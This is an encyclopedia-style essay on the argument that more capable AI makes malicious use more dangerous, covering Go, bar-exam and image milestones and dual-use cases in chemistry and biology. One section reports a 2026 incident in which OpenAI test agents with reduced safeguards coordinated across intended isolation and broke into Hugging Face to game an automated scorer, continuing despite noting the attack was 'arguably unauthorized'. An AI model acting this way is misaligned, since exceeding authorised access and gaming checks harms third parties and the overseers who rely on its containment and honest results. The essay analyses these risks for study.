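# Malicious use of advanced AI and the argument that growing capability raises the stakes

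## The claim that more capable AI makes misuse more dangerous

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI), or misuse, means the use of an AI system by a person or group who intends harm. Examples include a fraudster cloning a voice to beg a family for money and a criminal gang using a language model to write ransomware. Many researchers, companies and governments hold that misuse will do more damage as AI systems grow more capable, and some think the worst cases could kill people on a mass scale. They often cite success on harmless tasks, such as winning at the board game Go, passing the bar exam or producing a photorealistic image, as a sign of how fast capability is growing.

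The claim combines several separate claims about technology, criminals and defences, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### The systems involved

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A developer trains such a model on very large amounts of text, images or other data. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models every few months.

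Companies usually keep the weights of their frontier models on their own servers and let customers send requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. This difference matters for misuse because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks or restrict who can use it, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or checking customers' identities.

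An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a human directing each one. A chatbot can explain to a would-be intruder how computer networks work, but an agent can run commands on a computer, read the results and try something else, so its user needs less skill and patience.

### What counts as malicious use

Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition that includes every practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It also counts attacks on AI systems, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Such attacks exploit flaws in the AI, and a more capable car might well resist them. The argument about growing capability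 therefore depends on the narrower definition, in which the attacker uses the AI to cause harm.

Weaponisation, a still narrower term, means turning an AI system or its output into a means of attack. Someone who loads explosives onto a self-navigating drone weaponises the system, and someone who has a model write malicious software weaponises its output. A government that uses face recognition to track dissidents misuses AI without necessarily weaponising it. Such a government would deny that it intends harm, which is a problem for any definition based on intention. Brundage and colleagues address this by judging harm from the victim's point of view. The drawback is that their definition includes armies and police forces whose supporters consider their actions justified.

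The definition excludes three other kinds of danger. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a nurse trusts a model that gives a wrong drug dose. In misaligned behaviour, the system acts against what its developers and users want. In a race, competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, although none of them wants the result. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses almost the same categories, sorting the causes of catastrophe into intentional (malicious use), structural (races), accidental (failures inside organisations) and internal (AI systems that escape control).

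Distinguishing misuse from misalignment matters in practice because a remedy for one can do nothing for the other. Making a model perfectly obedient to its user would solve much of the misalignment problem, but it would also make the model more useful to a terrorist. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

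Real events can fall into more than one category of risk. If a careless company lets thieves copy its model, the theft exposes an organisational failure, and malicious use begins when the thieves use the model. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss a research team that openly releases a biology model in the hope of saving lives. The team is at worst reckless, and the malicious user is whoever later uses the model to make weapons. A person can also try to create an uncontrolled AI. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation where Hendrycks and his co-authors work, gives the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on GPT-4 a month after the model's launch in 2023, with the stated aim of "destroying humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but lacked the capability to achieve its openly malicious goal.

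### A hard case: the Hugging Face intrusion

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, looked like malicious use of a capable AI, but no malicious person was behind it. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company referred to an "attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement. It could not tell whether the intruder was running a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

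Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident.

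METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises to reconstruct the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a pass on impossible tasks. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions online. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

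OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, since it wanted attacks only on practice software, and no outside user gave an order. The best candidate for a malicious party is the agents themselves, because some of their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and they carried on. But if the agents had intentions, they were trying to get a passing score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product. The definition of malicious use also requires a person or group behind the act, and OpenAI itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR treats the event as a misalignment incident, which seems right. OpenAI's failure to contain the agents was also an organisational accident in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. Hugging Face came to a similar view. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes its chief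 executive, Clem Delangue, on the need to solve AI safety collaboratively, and reports his praise for OpenAI's help with the investigation.

If a ransomware gang had given the same agents the same target, every technical step could have been identical, and the event would have been a clear case of malicious use. The incident is therefore good evidence that models of mid-2026, with reduced safeguards, could sustain an intrusion into a real company over several days. It offers much less evidence about malicious actors. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that drove the attack used extraordinary amounts of computation, which few criminals could afford. Agents that abandon their assigned task to chase a score might also be unreliable for criminal use. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capability soon. If they do, attackers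 will no longer need access to a closed laboratory's model, though they will still have to pay to run one.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse but could not tell from them that no criminal was involved. The confusion lasted five days. Any count of AI misuse that relies on victims' reports could contain similar errors.

### How the claim developed

The 2018 study by Brundage and colleagues was the first full statement of the claim. It grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, security companies and OpenAI. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

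Brundage and colleagues reasoned from the properties of AI to changes in attacks. AI systems are often efficient, performing a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and often scalable, doing more of the same work with more computing power or more copies. They can exceed human ability and let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim, and new methods spread quickly. Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to one person. Tailoring makes a message more convincing but takes skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between sending a few good messages and many crude ones. Software that does the research and writing weakens that trade-off. More people can attempt the crime, each can attempt it more often, and targets that were once not worth the effort become worth it.

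*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that, unless adequate defences developed, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks typically more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. It did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. It treated progress at Go and in synthetic images as early indicators, but warned that researchers pick popular tasks partly because those tasks are tractable. Its scenarios described serious but bounded harms. In one, tens of millions of people each pay a 300-euro ransom, and in another, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

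Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety opened their chapter on malicious use with the sect Aum Shinrikyo. In 1995 the sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that when many people hold a sufficiently destructive technology, one of them is enough to cause disaster. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They wrote that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to create one, so AI assistants that multiplied that number would also multiply the risk.

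If each of $N$ people able to carry out such an attack has a small, independent chance $p$ of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is close to $Np$ as long as $Np$ is small. If $p$ were one in ten million, a figure invented for illustration, the yearly chance would be about 0.3% with 30,000 people and about 3% with 300,000.

The result depends on $p$ staying the same as $N$ grows, and there is no strong reason to think it would. Someone who gains knowledge from a chatbot may still lack a laboratory and practical skill, which would lower $p$. But newcomers would also skip the years of training that today's experts spent among colleagues who might notice something wrong, which could raise $p$. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no data to settle this, but they identified the quantity that matters, the number of people who are both able and willing.

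More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning effects of wide adoption such as job losses. Their malicious use category covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

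Bengio and colleagues forecast less than their predecessors and spend more effort separating what researchers know from what they do not. They report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would provide such help. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predicament an "evidence dilemma" because governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof. Their evidence stops before December 2025, more than half a year before the Hugging Face intrusion.

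### The argument in six premises

Taken together, these works contain an argument that none of them sets out step by step. It has six premises.

1. The general capability of AI systems keeps growing.
2. That growth carries over to harmful tasks.
3. It gives malicious actors real uplift: they achieve more with AI than they would have achieved without it.
4. Capable systems reach people who would use them for harm.
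5. Defences do not keep pace.
6. The worst outcomes are catastrophic, on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss.

If all six hold, more capable AI makes misuse more dangerous, up to catastrophe.

All six premises are empirical, but some are harder to test than others. Researchers can measure past growth in capability directly, and they can test models on harmful tasks or close stand-ins for them. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which is slower and more expensive. Whether capable systems reach willing attackers depends on motives and plans that those attackers hide. The premise about defences compares two things that are both changing, and is partly a forecast. Nobody can wait for data on catastrophes, so the last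 premise rests on models and historical analogies. It also requires a decision about how much harm to call catastrophic, which data cannot settle.

The argument weakens in different ways depending on which premise fails. If capability stopped growing, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues leave open for the years to 2030, misuse could still worsen for a while because existing models would keep spreading and criminals would keep learning to use them. If capability grew without carrying over to harmful tasks, we could infer nothing about weapons from an AI's success at Go. If AI gave criminals no added ability to do harm, they would use it the way they use word processors, and the harm would be about the same as before. If capable models never reached willing attackers, the danger would be limited to insiders and people who stole the models. If defences kept up, attacks might become much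 more common without doing more damage overall, which is why Brundage and colleagues made their forecast conditional.

The catastrophe premise is the only one the argument can lose and still matter. The first five premises alone support the conclusion that AI makes crime and repression worse. That would justify police work, regulation and better security, but not by itself the exceptional measures that some people propose because of possible mass deaths.

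The full conclusion requires all six premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about 26%. Independence is doubtful, because whatever drives general capability probably also drives harmful capability and uplift, and the true figure would then be higher. Even a 26% chance of a route to mass death would be ample reason to act. The calculation mainly guards against the common mistake of treating strong evidence for one premise as proof of the whole argument. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say of arguments for human extinction that evidence for one step does not automatically support the entire pathway. They also reject inferring greater danger from greater AI capability alone, since the result depends on access, safeguards and the possibility of recovery.

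The premises can also hold in one field and fail in another. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for fraud and for making sexual images without consent is well documented, though systematic data on its extent are scarce. Few people expect a single fraud to cause thousands of deaths, whereas the possible harm in biology is enormous. It is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling biological materials still holds back an attacker who has good instructions. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. AI manipulation works in experiments, though its documented use outside them is not yet widespread.

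This makes it easy to build a frightening argument by taking the willing users from fraud, the technical skill from hacking and the death toll from pandemics. The catastrophic conclusion follows only if all six premises are true of the same kind of attack.

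## What Go, the bar exam and photorealistic images show

The first premise of the argument is that the general capability of AI systems keeps growing. Its defenders often cite widely reported AI milestones on tasks with no harmful purpose. Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022) used progress in games, language and images to argue that AI would probably become far more powerful within decades. It focused mainly on unintended harm, but writers on misuse use the same examples. The Center for AI Safety counts AlphaGo's victory at Go and the abilities of the language model GPT-4 among the "unpredictable leaps" that make future risks hard to anticipate.

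A milestone can suggest that AI is progressing faster than people expected. It can also suggest that human ability is not a limit, so AI systems will surpass the best people. The boldest inference is that skill at a harmless task carries over to harmful ones, which is the second premise of the argument. These inferences need different evidence, and the three milestones support them to very different degrees.

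### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, and the game has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with fast search and a lot of built-in chess knowledge, but Go has too many possible sequences of moves for that approach. The best Go programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one.

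AlphaGo's neural networks first learned from human games which moves good players tend to choose. The program then played against itself and adjusted the networks towards moves that led to wins. During a match, the networks estimated which moves were promising and who was ahead, so the program had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself, with no human games. Before each move, the program searches ahead, and the search usually finds a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to pick that better move and to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats for millions of games. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as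 well as Go.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learned in a similar way and became the strongest Go program available to the public. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in it by training an attacking program against a frozen copy (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best human players.

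The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other people have since used the trick against several leading programs. The Center for AI Safety writes that the flaw let "even amateurs" defeat KataGo. The trick does not require professional strength, but the people who used it had studied it first.

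*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this flaw, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. Training KataGo on examples of the trick stopped the original attacker completely, but that attacker won 92% of its games after further training. After nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker won 81% of its games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Switching to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness.

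KataGo's play is therefore superhuman against ordinary opponents, but that is little guide to its worst games. Such weaknesses offer limited protection against misuse, because a victim would have to find a blind spot in an attacker's AI in time to exploit it, while an attacker can study a defensive system at leisure.

### The bar exam

Law graduates in the United States usually have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400, with half the points from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version with a score of 298, around the top 10% of test takers.

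GPT-4 is a large language model trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It was not built for law. The testers gave it each bar exam question as text. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an announcement from the university of one of the testers, reports that GPT-4 scored 75%, against a human average of 68%, and that the earlier model GPT-3.5 scored 50%, in the 10th percentile.

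In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and examined what percentile it corresponded to. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated its figure of about 90. That figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July and score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several other groups.

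| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean $\mu$ for first-time candidates is 287.6 points. To find the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely scores spread, he used New York's pass mark $x$ and pass rate:

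$$\sigma = \frac{x-\mu}{z}$$

Here $z$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark, follows from the share of candidates who fail. His results imply a $\sigma$ of about 35 points. A score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's score is at the 62nd percentile of all first-time candidates, which puts it at $(62-31)/(100-31)$, or about the 45th percentile, among those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but this calculation supports the 45th.

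According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject the lower percentile. Martínez has the better case on this point, because most people who heard "top 10%" would have assumed GPT-4 outscored nine out of ten new law graduates, and a comparison largely with people resitting the exam cannot support that.

The score is also partly uncertain. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original result. But the essay graders had no official marking guide, reported no training as bar examiners, and did not at first mark GPT-4's essays blind.

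GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked for an answer, and 79.5% when he added detailed instructions and worked examples. Those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates. A test of a dangerous skill could likewise underestimate what a model would do for a user who is better at prompting.

Passing the bar exam did not show that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and a lawyer's work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 had also absorbed so much legal text in training that the closed-book exam was effectively open-book. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective Indian law exams, but on written papers all five graders gave the human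 candidate a higher total.

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 remains after all these corrections. Among July candidates, Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 1st percentile and GPT-4 at the 68th. Later models improved further. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), three leading general-purpose models each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions, compared with about 49 at GPT-4's accuracy. Descrybe was promoting its own legal AI, so it had no reason to overstate the other models' performance.

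### Images and video

The first convincing synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains that these consist of two neural networks, one that generates images of faces and another that learns to tell them from real photographs. As training continues, the generated images become harder to distinguish from real ones. By the early 2020s the best images fooled most viewers, and people judged some synthetic faces to be human more often than real faces. But users had little control over whose face appeared or in what setting.

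Text-to-image models removed that limit. Many are diffusion models, which learn from captioned pictures to turn random noise, step by step, into an image that fits a description. Video is harder because each frame also has to be consistent with the ones around it. Early video systems generated a few key frames and filled in the gaps, while later ones process a whole clip together.

Runway (2025) says that its Gen-1 was the first publicly available video generation model and that the company was selling photorealistic video within about two years of releasing it. *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 MAGI-2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai, could produce 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue, sound effects and music in one pass. Video models still had faults that month. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*,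 a Chinese comparison, describes characters whose faces change between shots and shop signs full of garbled writing.

Researchers usually measure realism by mixing real and generated material and asking people which is which. With equal numbers of each, guessing gets 50% right on average. The most recent large study of video, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right. On average, they predicted their own scores accurately but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. They took the test in November 2025, so it does not cover the newest generators.

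People do much better in some tests. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 adults judged whether portraits were real or generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. Their average accuracy was 85.2%, but it fell with age, from about 88% for people in their 20s to about 66% for people in their 60s. These results contradict the common claim that nobody can tell AI-generated images from real ones any more.

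Studies from late 2025 found much lower accuracy. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers judged 60% of video clips correctly. They recognised 79% of the clips that software had made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those generated purely from text. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found 54% accuracy for still images. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), participants scored only 43% and recognised about one in five of the ChatGPT faces as synthetic. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people identified about two-thirds of real photographs and a little over half of AI images.

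Much of this variation comes from the choice of images. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of each synthetic face by hand to match a real photograph. Kim and Kim gave participants four practice rounds with feedback, and practice can help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), for example, a 30-minute lesson made analysts better at telling real images from generated ones.

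These percentages therefore cannot show how much realism has improved. Generators improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but accuracy did not fall steadily, because the test images kept changing and viewers may have been learning. The studies probably also overstate how well people spot fakes in daily life, where nobody warns them to look. A malicious user would pick the most convincing of many attempts, so the studies of hard cases are a better guide to deliberate deception than an average over typical images.

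A model that can generate a photorealistic video of a chemist at work may be unable to solve even basic chemistry problems. But image generation is useful for deception even if the skill does not transfer to other fields, because making a believable picture of a person is the same technical task whether the picture is for an advertisement or a fraudulent profile.

### General capability in 2026

AI has already passed all three milestones. In 2026, AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics and completed software work that would take a skilled person days.

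These achievements are stronger evidence of general capability than passing a bar exam. A model cannot have memorised the proof of an open problem, because no proof existed, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In a long software project, an agent has to divide up the work, test the results and correct its mistakes, which is much closer to what a complicated attack requires than answering exam questions is. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 kept up that kind of effort for several days.

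AI models have also become better at spotting fakes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on almost the same set of portraits that human volunteers had judged. In June 2026, the best models only matched adults in their 20s and 30s. Four weeks later, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s.

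The other results varied widely. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as fake, so its overall score matched that of people in their 20s. Claude Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's flagship models, scored 64%, slightly below people in their 60s. Kimi K3, which reportedly did very well on coding tests, came 12th of the 19. Even among general-purpose models, a high rank on another test was a poor predictor of rank on this one.

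### What follows from the milestones

Go and generated images most clearly support the view that AI has progressed faster than people expected. Go programs went from strong amateur level to beating Lee Sedol in four years. The Works in Progress article includes its author's 2022 prediction that machine-generated video would arrive in about a year, and it arrived in two months.

But surprise is a weak measure of progress because it depends on what people expected. The article cites a 2017 survey in which about a quarter of respondents expected human-level general AI within 20 years, while another quarter thought it would take at least 100. Almost any rate of progress would surprise some of them. People also choose milestones after the fact and leave out missed deadlines. The same article acknowledged that fully self-driving cars had still not arrived after a decade of promises.

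Repeated results on similar tests are better evidence for the first premise than any single surprise. General-purpose models' scores on multiple-choice bar questions rose from about 50% to 75% and then to around 90% in a little over three years. Together with the achievements of 2026, these scores make it very hard to dispute that capability has grown so far, but they do not show how long the growth will continue.

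Of the three milestones, Go gives by far the strongest support for the claim that human skill does not limit what AI can do. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples and surpassed every human player. The bar exam did not support the claim in 2023, when GPT-4 scored below the median of people who passed. Photorealistic images don't settle the question, since they are usually tested only on whether they fool a viewer. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do support the claim, because models solved problems that human experts had failed to solve, in a field much less confined than a board game.

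Self-play works in Go because the rules determine the winner of every game immediately and with little computation. Proof checkers and software tests give similar automatic feedback, as do practice hacking exercises in which a program either gets in or does not. But growing a pathogen takes materials, laboratory time and physical skill, and mistakes can take weeks to show up. AI's progress past human level in Go is therefore a better reason to expect superhuman hacking than superhuman laboratory work.

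AlphaGo's success at Go is almost no evidence that AI skill transfers to harmful tasks. The system took in a board position and put out a move, so a terrorist could not use it for anything else, however well it played. Researchers could reuse its training method, as AlphaZero showed, but only on tasks a computer could score, and each new game needed its own rules and training.

A general language model is different because one set of weights handles every request. The model that answered bar exam questions could also write code and explain chemistry, and a user could switch between these tasks by typing a new question. Its training material also overlaps with what an attacker needs, since the same knowledge of software can be used to repair a program or break into it. A model's success at a harmless task is therefore some evidence of how well it would do at harmful tasks that require the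 same knowledge and reasoning.

The bar exam result is still only partial evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but none on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate admissions test. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam for school students. If success at one written exam predicted so little about another, passing the bar exam could not show that GPT-4 would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have to test harmful skills directly, as they now do for biology and hacking.

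## Dual use of AI capabilities

The second premise of the argument is that as AI systems become more capable in general, they also become more capable at harmful tasks. The main reason to believe this is that many AI capabilities, such as knowledge of software, are dual use, meaning they serve both helpful and harmful purposes.

The premise requires more than dual use, because harmful skill also has to improve when developers are trying to improve something else. If the harmful task needs knowledge that ordinary work does not, developers may be able to leave that knowledge out.

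Most dual-use capabilities do harm only in some of their applications, but a few have little use except to do harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the examples of DeepNude, an application that used neural networks to undress people in photographs, and models built to remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images. Society would lose very little if such tools disappeared. However, DeepNude relied on the same ability to generate realistic images that ordinary photo editing uses, so suppressing the application does not suppress that ability.

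### A drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules

In 2020 an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse software like its own. The company's program MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them, normally taking points away from those it predicts will be toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, had the program favor predicted toxicity instead and look for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

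A 2015 Mac computer listed 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. The researchers had not entered the exact structure of VX, but the list included VX and other known chemical weapons. The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from King's College London, a co-author's university, called it a "wake-up call" for drug companies.

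The experiment is a clear example of dual use. Drug companies need to predict toxicity to avoid it, but chemists could use the same predictions to find toxic molecules. Any improvement to the predictor for one purpose also improves it for the other. The company had previously used MegaSyn to look for molecules that act on the same target in the body as VX, because drugs of that type can treat neurodegenerative diseases.

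Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program and decided not even to narrow down the list by computer, so nobody knows how many of the 40,000 are as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could produce. The presence of known weapons on the list is some evidence that the scores track real toxicity, but it doesn't show whether any particular new molecule is dangerous. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory often proved impossible in practice.

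It is also unclear how much a list of new poisons would help an attacker. Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict the chemicals rather than information about their toxicity. If the main obstacle is production, a list of 40,000 more candidates would not remove it.

The experiment also has little to do with growing capability, since it needed only public data and an old computer. AI's record in designing proteins and genomes is better evidence that capabilities are growing.

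### Proteins and viral genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers can write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text, and genomic language models do the same with DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what these models can do. ProGen, a protein model, produced working enzymes that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods.

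More recently, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude autonomously designed new binding proteins, and experiments confirmed that they worked. This matters more for the second premise than the specialist results do, because developers built ProGen and AlphaProteo to design proteins, whereas Claude also writes software and answers legal questions.

Researchers have moved from designing single proteins with AI to designing whole viruses. A team used the genomic models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The study appeared in *Science* in summer 2026, about a year after its first public version. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones and endanger only the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses like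 these might one day kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and newly designed viral shells might carry gene therapies into the body.

This is still a long way from a new human disease. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, writing a genome, building a living organism and producing a hazardous one as distinct achievements. To cause a pandemic, a virus would also need some combination of traits such as efficient replication in people, transmissibility and immune evasion. As of their September 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. Evo 2 could produce viable phages only when their sequences were close to known ones.

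Researchers would have little reason to publish such a study, so its absence is weaker evidence than it looks. There is still a technical gap, however. The phage work shows that AI can now write a small functioning genome, a skill that a designer of harmful viruses would also need, but not that AI can give a virus the traits that would make it dangerous to people.

### Five biological cases at Anthropic

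Dual use makes it hard to judge the people who use a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Claude's part |
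|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Safeguards blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research outputs |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early recognition of natural strains that threaten people | A strain that spreads between people | Planning and data analysis, on older and weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Ways to weaken such viruses | Ways to strengthen them | Drafted a grant application in about an hour |
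| A collection of animal venoms and a system for designing new ones | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Helped build both |
| Redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Mostly medical, by the researcher's account | New toxic agents | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

In each case the same experiments could serve either purpose, so the content of the requests did not reveal the scientist's intent. The context gave Anthropic some grounds for suspicion. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. In the toxin case, the scientist asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

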